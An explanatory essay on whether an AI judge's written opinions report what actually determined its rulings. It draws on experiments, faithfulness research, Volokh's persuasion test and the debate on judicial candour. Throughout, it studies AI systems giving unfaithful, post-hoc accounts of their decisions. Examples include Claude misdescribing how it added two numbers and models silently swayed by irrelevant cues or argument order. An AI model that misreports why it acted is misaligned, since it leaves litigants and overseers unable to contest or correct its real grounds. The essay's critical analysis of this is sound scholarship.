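# Whether an AI judge's written reasons reflect what determined its ruling

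## How an AI judge produces a ruling and an opinion

An AI judge is a language model that decides a legal dispute and writes an opinion giving reasons for its decision. The ruling is the outcome of the case, such as "affirmed" or "judgment for the tenant". (Machine-learning researchers also use "LLM-as-a-judge" for a model that grades the text of other models.) Most of the evidence about AI judges comes from experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the papers of a simulated war crimes appeal and told it to affirm or reverse the conviction and give its reasons in a brief paragraph. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave the newer GPT-5 an ordinary dispute about a car accident. They point out that judges and arbitrators already use off-the-shelf models in their work.

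Readers normally take a court's opinion as an account of why the case came out as it did. The way language models generate text does not guarantee that their opinions reflect what produced their rulings. A model can write a competent opinion for either party.

In a hypothetical case, a tenant sues to recover a $1,200 deposit. By statute, a landlord who doesn't send an itemised list of deductions within 30 days must return the whole deposit, unless the landlord was still waiting for a contractor's bill. This landlord received a bill for a carpet repair on day 32, and the list came on day 34. The file also improperly includes a note in which a court clerk wrote that the landlord should win. The AI judge rules for the landlord, and its opinion cites the exception but doesn't mention the note.

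The exception may have decided the case, with the clerk's note making no difference. Or the note may have tipped the outcome, and the exception provided an acceptable justification for it. The opinion could have the same wording in both cases. The operative ground is the factor that actually produced the ruling, so that changing it could have changed the outcome. A cue is a legally irrelevant item in the input that can shift the answer, and the clerk's note was one if it had any effect.

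### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In each round of generation, as Raschka describes in *Autoregressive text generation*, the model takes in the whole text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted toward more probable tokens. It adds that token to the end of the text, and the next round starts from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

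Suppose the AI judge has read the deposit file, has written "Judgment for the", and gives "landlord" a probability of 70% and "tenant" 30% as the next token. If the software always takes the most probable token, the landlord wins every time. If it draws at random according to these probabilities, the tenant wins about three runs in ten, on the same facts and the same law. Posner and Saran found variation of this kind. When they later repeated their 100 trials with the same prompts and the same seeds, which are supposed to fix the random draws, 24 trials came out differently. Nothing in the file can explain those differences, and an opinion is unlikely to mention chance as a reason for the ruling.

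Each token can depend only on the text before it, so a sentence in the opinion cannot have caused a ruling that comes earlier. The ruling can influence the opinion, because once "landlord" is in the text, that word is part of the model's input for every later sentence.

The order of the words is a poor guide to when the model settled on an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude, the company's own model, completed a rhyming couplet. The rhyme word, "rabbit", was already active in the model's internal state before it began the second line, and when researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. An AI judge could in principle hold an outcome in its internal state in the same way while writing several paragraphs of apparent deliberation.

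### Reasoning text, ruling and opinion

Many current models write intermediate text, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text to break a problem into steps, and providers often hide it from the user. An AI judge of this type therefore produces a reasoning text, a ruling and an opinion. The same token loop generates all three, but they can be inconsistent with one another.

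An AI judge can produce a ruling without an opinion. Posner and Saran worried that asking for a rationale might affect the decision, so they also ran a prompt that asked only for the decision, and the results were much the same. The ruling and the opinion can also conflict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 model set-ups decide hard appeals after reading an argument for each side, and told them to put only the winner's name on the last line. Occasionally that name contradicted the reasoning above it. The researchers counted the name as the outcome because the alternative was to re-read 24,000 trials. A court that used such a system would face the same choice, and would presumably also treat the name on the last line as the ruling.

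Designers also set separate requirements for the opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a system that drafts decisions for Poland's National Board of Appeal. For each allegation, the system generates an outcome (upheld, dismissed or partially upheld) and a concise justification. The justification must link facts to legal provisions in the style of the Board's real judgments, and it can fully meet that requirement regardless of what produced the outcome.

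### Three orders of production

A designer can have the model produce these outputs in different orders, and the order limits what the operative ground could have been.

In the simplest arrangement, the model gives its ruling before its opinion, as when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for a decision and then a rationale. When the model outputs "landlord", it has not yet written any of the opinion, so something else must have determined the ruling: the file, the instructions, habits picked up in training, or the random draw. One such habit might be a tendency to affirm, which Posner and Saran suspect in GPT-4o because most real appeals end that way. The opinion can still be accurate, for example if it cites the exception and the exception is what raised the score of "landlord". But if the clerk's note had raised the score instead, the model would have had the same task of writing good reasons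 for a landlord's win. Reasons that a model writes to support an answer it reached on other grounds are a post-hoc rationalization.

A model can instead write its reasoning first, then the ruling, then the opinion. *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society of language-model agents, has a judge that works roughly like this. Its prompt asks for four steps of reasoning and then a form with fields in a fixed order: reasoning steps, verdict, justification, applicable law, and the calculation of compensation and penalty. The justification is supposed to summarize the reasoning concisely. A written reasoning step can be an operative ground here because it is already in the text when the model picks the verdict. In the deposit case, the step might be "the bill came on day 32, so the exception applies". The model fills in the applicable law after the verdict, so that entry cannot have guided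 the outcome unless the law already came up in the reasoning steps.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report other researchers' view that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, because the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. They add that a model might rely on the text to reach its answer on one prompt but not on another. Even if the reasoning text records every influence on the ruling, the opinion may not. A concise summary can drop a line such as "the clerk favours the landlord", and a reader who sees only the opinion has no way to notice.

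In the remaining arrangement, the model writes a complete opinion for the tenant and another for the landlord, and then it or another program chooses between them. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) defends something close to this, arguing that an AI judge should pick whichever result it can support with the most persuasive explanation. He also imagines a "Judge Robby" that generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. He offers it as an example of a system that is very far from ordinary rule-following but might still produce persuasive opinions, though he does not think it is necessarily a good design.

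When an AI judge selects between draft opinions, the reasons in a draft can directly affect the ruling. The landlord's draft may have won because it made a stronger argument from the exception. The operative ground is whatever determined the selection. That could be the legal argument, but it could equally be the draft's length or tone, its position in the prompt, or the clerk's note if the selecting program has access to the file. Suttle and Lillis found that all their AI judges were influenced to some degree by which model had written the arguments. The winning draft gives reasons why the landlord should win, but the model wrote it before the drafts were compared, so it cannot contain the reason it beat the other draft. A truthful account of the ruling would need another paragraph explaining the selection, which the system has not been asked to write.

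### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An AI judge's stated reasons for a ruling are therefore faithful when they correctly report what determined it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. That text will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided.

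They also give a legal example. A judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting, because the judge will act on it.

Under these definitions, readers cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need the explanation. A panel of retired judges who admired the deposit opinion would be measuring its plausibility. Researchers have to measure faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, warns that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Faithfulness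 is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process behind it, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of input.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a ruling means stating what caused it, while justifying it means giving considerations that support it. "The reason for the decision" can mean either, but the two can differ even for a simple sum. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 along parallel internal paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it and confirm the sum, but it is wrong as an explanation of how Claude reached 95.

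The same may be true of the deposit opinion. If the bill came on day 32 and the exception covers it, the opinion justifies the ruling even if the clerk's note caused it. An opinion that read "judgment for the landlord, because the clerk recommended it" might be faithful, but it would not justify the ruling.

Volokh builds on this distinction by deliberately asking only that an AI judge articulate reasons supporting its result, not that it explain why it reached that result. He accepts that those reasons might not match what went on inside the program, and he proposes accepting an AI judge if expert readers find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. By contrast, Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a system that predicts a choice and then narrates it persuasively may be useful, but its success is no evidence that the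 narration reflects what produced the choice. Wang is writing about language models that give accounts of human choices, but the same reasoning applies to a model's account of its own ruling.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues give the most detailed account of what faithfulness requires. They define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified description of cause and effect that keeps the parts that mattered but need not report every internal operation. They break this definition into four conditions, which they wrote for reasoning text but which apply just as well to an opinion.

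| Condition | What it requires | How the deposit opinion could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step makes a difference to the answer. | The AI judge would still have ruled for the landlord if the file had shown that no bill was outstanding. |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else. | The clerk's note produced the ruling, and the model attached the exception afterwards. |
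| Completeness | The explanation discloses every critical cause. | The exception and the note were both needed to tip the case, and the opinion gives only the exception. |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the standards of the field, such as logic and legal constraints. | The opinion treats day 34 as falling within a 30-day limit. |

When people call an opinion a rationalization, they usually mean that it fails the condition of causal dependence. Barez and colleagues illustrate this failure with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. The perimeter is 30 cm, but a line inserted into the prompt gives it as 32. A model may work through the geometry correctly, copy 32 at the last step and never mention the inserted line. The answer then came from that line, although the written steps appear to have produced it.

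The swap test checks for these failures by running the same case twice, with one element changed, to see whether the ruling changes. If the tenant wins when the clerk's note is removed, and repeated runs rule out chance, the note was an operative ground and the opinion was at best incomplete. If the ruling stays the same, the note may have had no influence, or the note and the exception may each have been enough to produce the ruling, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

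Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning correctly, yet a few lines later they treat all four conditions as jointly necessary. For legal opinions, it seems better not to require soundness. Soundness concerns whether the reasons justify the ruling, while the other conditions concern whether they explain it, and an appeal court can use an accurate report of a bad reason. If the AI judge ruled for the landlord because it took day 34 to be within the limit, an opinion that stated this mistake would give the tenant a ground of appeal, whereas a sounder opinion, with the exception written in afterwards, would hide the mistake.

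## The view that persuasive reasons are enough

In 2019, Volokh proposed that courts accept an AI judge whose opinions persuade expert readers. No program could draft a competent legal brief at the time, so he framed the argument as a thought experiment about what would follow if one ever could. Programs are now much closer to that ability. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) recounts how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. Unikowsky claimed in July 2025 that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate before the Court, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question.

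Volokh starts with jobs where the method seems not to matter. A court that needs an interpreter wants accurate translation, and a client who pays for a brief wants one that wins. Neither has much reason to ask whether a program that delivers this understands the documents. Volokh thinks the same is true of judging, and that a system that reliably writes sound opinions is fit to judge. He considers the written opinions necessary because he doubts that an AI judge that issued rulings without reasons would be credible.

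His benchmark is the average human in the job. A self-driving car is useful once it matches ordinary drivers, and an AI judge would likewise need to match the average judge it replaces. For a supreme court, the comparison is with the experienced appellate judges who are the usual candidates.

Volokh measures the quality of a judicial opinion by whether it persuades. Lawyers disagree about which outcomes are correct, fair or wise, and he observes that one reader may find several positions defensible as correct. But a reader can always report whether an opinion persuaded them of its result. He applies this measure only to questions of law and to the application of law to facts. For fact-finding, such as deciding which witness is lying, he wants accuracy tested on cases where the organisers know the truth.

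### The blind competition

Volokh calls his test the Modified John Henry Test, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. In his general version, a program and ten average human contestants each do the same ten tasks, and ten experts rate the work without knowing which contestant is the program. In a test of an AI judge, the tasks would be cases to decide and the experts might be retired judges. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded them at least as often as the average human contestant's did.

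To pass Volokh's test, an AI judge must convince the evaluator that its result is right. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive without accepting its conclusion, and Volokh would not count such praise. He thinks this standard leaves sceptics little basis for objecting, since it would be odd to say that a judge's decisions keep persuading you but that it is still bad at judging.

A program would first draft opinions for human judges, who would check every one. If the judges almost never needed to change the drafts, and the program passed the competition, it would get the power to decide cases itself. Volokh compares this to a law firm promoting an associate to partner, where one overall assessment replaces the review of each piece of work. He suggests testing the idea in arbitration, because the parties can consent to it. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, reports that the American Arbitration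 Association launched an AI arbitration service in 2026, though a person still reviews and validates the output.

A 2025 study by Nyarko and colleagues comes closest to Volokh's competition among the work Posner and Saran survey. In it, law professors preferred a model's answers to students' questions about contract law over other law professors' answers, but explaining a doctrine to a student is very different from deciding a contested case.

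### Hal and Robby

Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whose 2014 paper Volokh answers, object that judges must follow rules and that a program cannot do so. They argue that following a rule means taking part in the social practice around it and treating it as binding, so output that happens to fit the rule is not enough. "The process is the point of the exercise," Kerr says in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018).

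Volokh replies with two imaginary designs. Judge Hal's programmers give it the rules of law and instructions for applying them and reconciling conflicts between them. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Suppose Robby's opinions persuade the evaluators more often than Hal's. Since the evaluators expect opinions to be consistent with the law, they must think Robby's fit the rules better. Volokh concludes that it shouldn't matter that only Hal follows rules internally. If Hal won instead, it would be because its output was better, not because it followed rules internally.

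This is a good answer to whether Robby's opinions are consistent with the law, but it doesn't settle whether the law determined Robby's rulings. The screen removes opinions that conflict with precedent. If an opinion for the landlord and an opinion for the tenant both pass, something other than the screen must determine the ruling.

### Sincerity and supporting reasons

In a passage headed "Sincerity", Volokh explains why he asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision. One reason is that it's unclear what a true account would consist of. A program that applied a series of if-then tests could list the tests the case satisfied, and one that weighed factors could report the weights. But a neural network could report only that it had applied some mathematical transformations to values drawn from the file, which might mean nothing to a reader. He adds that human judges often can't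 say with confidence why they decided as they did.

He concedes in note 84 that these reasons may differ from the program's internal ones, but he still calls them explanations, by which he means reasons that persuade the reader that the decision is sound. They are justifications in the sense used earlier.

Volokh doesn't think this makes an AI judge dishonest. He would condemn a human judge who chose a result to please voters before an election, because people want judges to act on their real views. An AI judge has no real views, so on his account it can be neither sincere nor insincere. This answers a complaint about the judge's character, but the tenant in the deposit case objects that a clerk's note may have cost her $1,200 and that she can't tell from the opinion whether it did.

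Two other passages in the essay fit poorly with this position. On fact-finding, Volokh writes that a program should be able to lay out its chain of inference in a way that humans can understand, even if machine learning produced unexpected steps, which sounds like a request for the real inference. He also says that an AI judge has no personal standing that might make people trust it, so only its written justifications can make them accept its decisions. He infers that people could be more confident that those decisions are defensible. That follows, since a persuasive opinion shows that someone can defend the ruling, but such an opinion doesn't show that the AI judge would have ruled the same way if the clerk had said nothing.

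### Choosing the result with the most persuasive opinion

Volokh gives a formula for the design in which an AI judge drafts an opinion for each possible result, scores the drafts for persuasiveness and adopts the highest-scoring one. R is the set of possible results, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P(o) is the persuasiveness of opinion o to a particular evaluating body. The program chooses a result *a* from R for which no other result *b* has P(M(b)) > P(M(a)), and publishes M(a).

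In the deposit case, the AI judge rules for the landlord if it assigns a higher probability to that ruling than to one for the tenant. This comparison decides the case, but the published opinion doesn't mention it.

The reasons in the opinion can still be operative, because they help to set the score. Suppose that the scoring program rates opinions from 0 to 100 and gives these invented scores:

| Version of the file | Best opinion for the landlord | Best opinion for the tenant | Ruling |
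|---|---|---|---|
| Bill arrives on day 32, clerk's note included | 74 | 71 | Landlord |
| No bill outstanding, clerk's note included | 30 | 88 | Tenant |
| Bill arrives on day 32, clerk's note removed | 70 | 71 | Tenant |

Without the outstanding bill, the landlord can't use the exception, so the landlord loses. The exception was therefore an operative ground, and the opinion reports it correctly. The landlord also loses without the note, so the note was an operative ground too, but the opinion omits it. The opinion therefore meets the condition of causal relevance but not that of completeness.

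This improves on an AI judge that gives its ruling first, but how much depends on the gap between the two opinions' scores. If the landlord had sent the list on day 90 with no bill outstanding, the tenant's opinion might lead by 60 points, and a note worth four points would not change the ruling. In a close case, the legal reasons give both opinions about the same score, so small influences decide the ruling. A reader can't tell from the opinion how large the gap was.

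The note could affect the ruling in two ways. It could raise the landlord's score directly if the scoring program has access to the file, though Volokh's formula seems to exclude this because P depends only on the opinion and its audience. It could also affect the drafting. M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for a result, but a real program can only publish the best draft it produced, and a model that has read the clerk's view might produce a better draft for the landlord.

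Suttle and Lillis give some idea of what else might move the scores, although their AI judges decided cases after reading advocates' arguments rather than ranking finished opinions. Legal content had some effect. In one experiment, a model argued against itself, and only one copy had a summary of the arguments from the real litigation. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but only 51% to 68% of the time. The number of arguments, which no opinion would list among its reasons, also affected some AI judges. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer arguments, while the Qwen models tended to favour the side that made more.

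Volokh would accept any program that passes his competition, even one that doesn't follow this design and instead chooses a ruling first and then writes a defence of it. His standard therefore gives less assurance than his design does that the stated reasons determined the ruling.

### Two persuasive opinions for one case

In a good opinion for the landlord, the judge would argue that the statute excuses a landlord who is still waiting for a bill, that this landlord was waiting on day 30, and that the list came two days after the bill. In a good opinion for the tenant, the judge would argue that the exception lasts only as long as the wait, that the wait ended on day 32, and that courts should read exceptions to a tenant-protection rule narrowly. A careful reader might agree with whichever opinion they were shown.

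If the clerk's note tips the choice, the court publishes the opinion favoring the landlord. Without the note, it would publish the one favoring the tenant. The evaluators would find either opinion persuasive, so the AI judge does equally well in the competition either way. Over many close cases, landlords with a friend in the clerk's office could keep winning without any single opinion looking weak.

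Volokh's insistence on actual persuasion helps a little. An evaluator who reads both opinions can't agree with both results, and in the competition a human contestant may have ruled the other way on the same facts. His first version of the design offers more protection, because the program drafts an opinion for each outcome and a human judge reads them all before adopting one, which lets the judge see how close the case is. Once the program has the power to decide, the public sees only the opinion it chose.

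The objection applies only where both sides have a persuasive case. An AI judge that met Volokh's standard would rarely reach an indefensible ruling, because a cue can't lead it to an opinion that nobody could write convincingly. But appeal judges often disagree seriously enough to publish a majority opinion and a dissent. Suttle and Lillis took their 15 cases from split decisions in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and randomly assigned AI advocates to the two sides. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging.

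Suttle and Lillis then took the cases argued by their most unevenly matched pair of advocates and reran them with the parties and arguments in the opposite order. Between 11% and 58% of the rulings changed, with a range of 11% to 18% for the large closed models. They conclude that order has an effect beyond the models' ordinary instability, but this is less certain for some of the large closed models. Those models departed from their usual answer in 3% to 11% of runs even with no arguments to read, and comparing two runs roughly doubles the chance of a mismatch. Whether order or chance was responsible may make little difference to the losing party, since the opinion would mention neither.

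### Tests for prejudice

Volokh proposes safeguards that don't rely on readers of opinions to detect such influences, beginning with the AI judge's design. Programmers could make the AI judge ignore attributes such as race, check its training data for bias, and give it no channel for private communications about a case. Without such a channel, the clerk's note might have stayed out of the file.

Volokh would also have examiners periodically give the program pairs of cases with the same facts but different demographic details for a witness. If the results differed, the examiners could ask the program to explain why, and programmers would correct the program if its explanation didn't persuade the evaluators. Public access to the program would let advocacy groups run their own tests. Volokh accepts that some biases may be too subtle to notice, and asks only that AI judges be at least as fair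 as human judges, who can't reliably be given the same case twice.

An AI judge can pass a test of whether legally irrelevant facts about a defendant change its ruling. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal and varied the defendant. In some versions he was a Croat who regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and in others he was a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o disregarded the difference, unlike the federal judges in the original experiment.

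A good result on one cue is weak evidence about others, however. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal sentencing. They changed one detail at a time in real court documents, covering 65 factors that should not affect the sentence. These included familiar factors, such as the defendant's sex and ethnicity, and procedural ones, such as the level of the court, the sex of the defence lawyer, and whether the trial was broadcast online. They found inconsistency and bias across the models. The bias was most pronounced for demographic factors, but it was slightly greater for procedural factors than for those connected with the crime and the parties. Tests that changed only a witness's race or sex would miss much of this.

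To answer the two-opinions objection, the tests would have to cover at least that range, as well as the order of the arguments, the skill of the advocates, stray text like the clerk's note, and the wording of submissions. Volokh himself worries that an AI judge might respond to particular words that happened to accompany success in past cases. If litigants could run the program freely, they could try thousands of versions of a submission to find such words. Because one program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, finding them would be worth far more than knowing one human judge's weakness.

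Examiners would also need plenty of close cases, because a four-point influence won't change the ruling in a case with a 60-point gap. They would have to test the whole system, since checking only the drafts would miss a bias in the program that selects between them. And they would need to decide, case by case, which details are legally irrelevant. Hu and colleagues left some crimes out of some tests for this reason. A defendant's occupation, for example, can be legally relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

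Letting the program explain its discrepancies weakens the safeguard. A program that can write a persuasive opinion for either party can probably write a persuasive account of why two nearly identical cases came out differently. Volokh accepts that such accounts may not match what happened inside the program. If the landlord wins when the main witness is a man and loses when the witness is a woman, the program might attribute the loss to a small gap in the testimony that is present in both files. It would be safer to treat every repeatable difference in outcome as a failure unless the law makes the changed detail relevant.

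Tests for prejudice can show that particular details did not change the rulings in the cases tested, but they don't identify what the rulings did depend on. An AI judge could pass all these tests, win the blind competition, and still decide close cases by a random draw or a habit of affirming, adding good reasons afterwards. A court could accept such a judge under Volokh's standard.

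## The view that the stated reasons must be the real ones

If the tenant in the deposit case lost because of the clerk's note, the court told her something untrue, even if its argument about the contractor's bill was good. Her complaint reflects the view, opposed to Volokh's, that a ruling is justified only if it rests on the reasons the court gives for it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes the most radical argument for this view in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He supposes that an AI judge writes opinions indistinguishable from those of a good human judge, and argues that a decent legal system should still reject the AI judge.

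### The syntax monster

The argument builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict the same event from different "stances". Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett imagined Martians so good at this that they could predict the Dow Jones index's closing value by tracking particles, without any concept of brokers or bids. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a syntactical stance, in which one predicts future texts from patterns in existing ones.

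He then imagines a universe in which every text is predictable in this way, and a "syntax monster" that can predict them. The monster takes in the parties' filings and a vast body of earlier writing, and produces, word for word, the opinion a human judge would have written. People decide to give it the judge's job.

The monster rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. A human judge could cite a rule about debts. The monster's true answer would be that certain characters follow others with a certain regularity in certain texts. A Martian judge would talk about the positions of particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls these answers unresponsive because Tom wants to know what justifies the demand for his money, and he learns only how someone could have predicted it. If that were all a court could offer, he thinks, Tom could reasonably laugh and leave.

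The monster's opinion contains legal reasons, since it matches the human judge's opinion exactly, but those reasons didn't determine its ruling. This wouldn't matter in some jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, for example, because those forecasts rest on correlations anyway. But people expect a judge's decision to be based on at least an attempt to justify it, even if that attempt fails, and a correlation isn't such an attempt.

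The final step extends this to real AI. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that AI systems, however advanced, will go on producing their outputs from statistical correlations. On his view, saying that such a system "decides" a case is a metaphor for saying that it predicts which outcome humans would regard as correct. Better data makes the predictions more accurate, but they still rest on correlations. The argument doesn't depend on models making mistakes, lacking consciousness, failing to understand language or having unreadable inner workings.

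He argues against Volokh that a valid judgment probably needs supporting reasons but that they are not enough. His best point is that in close cases, often no outcome is uniquely right beforehand, and people accept the result partly because it came from a process that decides cases on reasons. If an AI judge chose between two defensible outcomes by correlation, people would not have that reason to accept its ruling, and an argument written for the ruling afterwards wouldn't supply it. This explains why the two persuasive opinions in the deposit case are troubling. Each justifies its own result about equally well, so neither can justify choosing one result over the other.

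Ebrahimi Afrouzi also rejects the compromise of having human judges review the output. To supply the missing rationale, they would have to decide each case from scratch, which would make the AI ruling redundant. Overworked reviewers might instead approve whatever the AI judge had written.

### Models that reason before they rule

The syntax monster has no rationale because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can only predict. How a real model reaches a ruling is an empirical question. Suppose an AI judge, before picking a winner, reasons that a statutory exception applies. If a swap test that deletes the exception from the statute changes both the reasoning and the ruling, the exception helped produce the ruling. It is hard to see why this would be a weaker legal basis than a human judge's reliance on the same exception.

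He anticipates something like this in a footnote, where he says that an AI system's rationale comes down to correlations, however many times we "pass the ball". On this account, the reasoning step is just one more prediction. But a complete description of a process at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another. The Martian can predict a human judge from particles alone, but we don't conclude from this that the judge has no reasons.

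Ebrahimi Afrouzi relies on the same distinction when he defends human judges. He answers the objection that their rulings reduce to brain processes by saying that judges reason at the level of conscious thought, which doesn't reduce to those processes. He says models have no equivalent level because algorithms do reduce to the activity of circuits. This is a substantial claim about minds and machines, and it fits poorly with his statement that he assumes nothing about how human brains work.

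His account of AI as pure prediction also fits some models better than others. Developers now train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as correct calculations, whether or not a person would have written the same steps. Fewer legal answers can be checked this way, so training on them probably relies more on human graders' approval. His account may therefore be more accurate for legal opinions than for mathematics.

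The standard he sets for human judges is deliberately low. A ruling passes if it draws on any normative material, such as a rule, a precedent or some other legal value. Mechanical rule-following passes, and he adds in a note that even a tyrant's whims do. An AI judge whose ruling depended on the statutory exception would seem to pass too. The argument therefore counts against an AI judge that would have ruled the same way whatever law was in the file, but it doesn't rule out every AI judge.

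Such a weak requirement also does little for the tenant. If the exception and the clerk's note together determined the ruling, a legal rule was among the causes, so the ruling meets the requirement even though the opinion omits the note. Anyone who wants published reasons to match the actual ones needs a further argument, and legal scholars have developed one about human judges.

### Candour and sincerity

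Almost no one opposes judicial candour, Fallon writes in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), answering a question David Shapiro raised in "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987). Fallon thinks it is harder to say what candour means. A demanding definition requires judges to give a complete account of what led them to a decision. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defends a weaker duty, under which judges should not, barring exceptional circumstances, say things about their reasons that they think are false or seriously misleading. Schwartzman holds that candour may be desirable, but that a judge who gives a sincere justification has met the demands of legitimate adjudication.

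Neither sincerity nor full candour transfers neatly to an AI judge. Sincerity concerns what a speaker believes, and Volokh denies that an AI judge has any views to misreport. Even a sincere human judge can be mistaken about why she ruled as she did, so sincerity doesn't guarantee faithful reasons. It does make them more likely, because a judge who believes that a reason decides the case will normally act on that belief. An AI judge needs some other link between its reasons and its ruling. The nearest equivalent of sincerity is causal dependence, which means that the ruling rests on the stated reasons and not on something else. The nearest equivalent of full candour also requires the stated reasons to be complete.

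The case for requiring such a link rests on what people lose without it, even if nobody has lied.

The losing party can't contest the ground on which she actually lost. The tenant's lawyer will argue on appeal about whether the exception ended on day 32, and the clerk's note, which would have been easy to attack, will never come up. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) describe the same problem with AI systems used in court, where litigants given unfaithful explanations may focus on factors that barely affected the result.

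Appeal judges read an opinion partly to find mistakes in how the lower court decided. If the opinion only defends a result that the AI judge reached in some other way, those mistakes won't be in it. The appeal judges might reject the stated reason and send the case back, but the AI judge could then issue the same ruling with a new reason, because the old one never affected the outcome.

When judges' stated reasons aren't their real ones, the public loses control over officials it did not elect. Krotoszynski (2022) considers the objection that politicians routinely say one thing and do another. He replies that politicians have won an election, whereas a US federal judge is appointed for life and never faces the voters. He cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for the view that the legitimacy of a constitutional court's judgment depends on the quality and sincerity of its reasons. Voters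 can't remove an AI judge either, and a duty to follow the law would do little to restrain it if it could reach a result on other grounds and cite the law afterwards.

### Motivating reasons and justifying reasons

The main reply to this view is that a justification can be sound whatever its author's motives. A mathematical proof is no less valid if its author wrote it only to win a prize. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) applies this idea to decisions by public authorities.

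Sarid and Ben-Zvi argued in 2023 that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of a decision and that the official actually took into account. They were criticising the "universal inscrutability argument", which holds that the law shouldn't demand more explanation from AI than from people, because nobody can see inside a brain any better than inside a neural network. They reply that the law never required a description of anyone's brain chemistry. People ask officials what reasons moved them, accept the answers as revealing those reasons, and scrutinise the decision accordingly, so in that sense, they say, humans are not black boxes.

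Slosser and Olsen agree that a legal explanation must offer a justification, but deny that the justification must come from anyone's motivation. The causes of an official's decision may have nothing to do with what justifies it in law. They argue that if an AI system can give justifying reasons as well as people can, only the quality of those reasons matters. They add that an official acts for an institution, so if any motivation counts, it is the institution's. An official asked to elaborate on a decision has to reconstruct the institution's reasons, not personal ones.

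The reply is right about arguments, but it fails where the law would allow either side to win. If the court in such a case ruled for the landlord because of the clerk's note, it treated the tenant worse than other tenants for no legal reason, even if its argument about the exception was sound.

The appeal to institutional motives doesn't avoid this problem, because an institution's reasons for deciding are the ones it acts on. If a court installs an AI judge that tends to favour whichever party the clerks favour, the court decides cases partly by its clerks' preferences, whatever reasons it gives in its opinions. Slosser and Olsen themselves want institutions that can guard against "persuasive, yet false explanations". If that includes explanations that misreport how a decision was made, then the quality of the justifying reasons isn't all that matters.

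Legal systems accept jury verdicts that come with no reasons at all, which may seem to support their side. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this the only objection he may need to keep worrying about. He suggests that juries decide questions of fact, where causes and correlations are acceptable grounds, or that each juror has a proper reason but keeps it secret. A jury also can't mislead anyone about its reasons, because it publishes none. The parties know they haven't received an explanation, whereas the tenant believes she has.

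### Three US Supreme Court decisions

American courts have faced a version of this dispute in cases about government agencies, and their decisions support each side in part.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Commission, which regulates securities. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved a reorganisation that required the managers to surrender those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. It said it was applying principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust.

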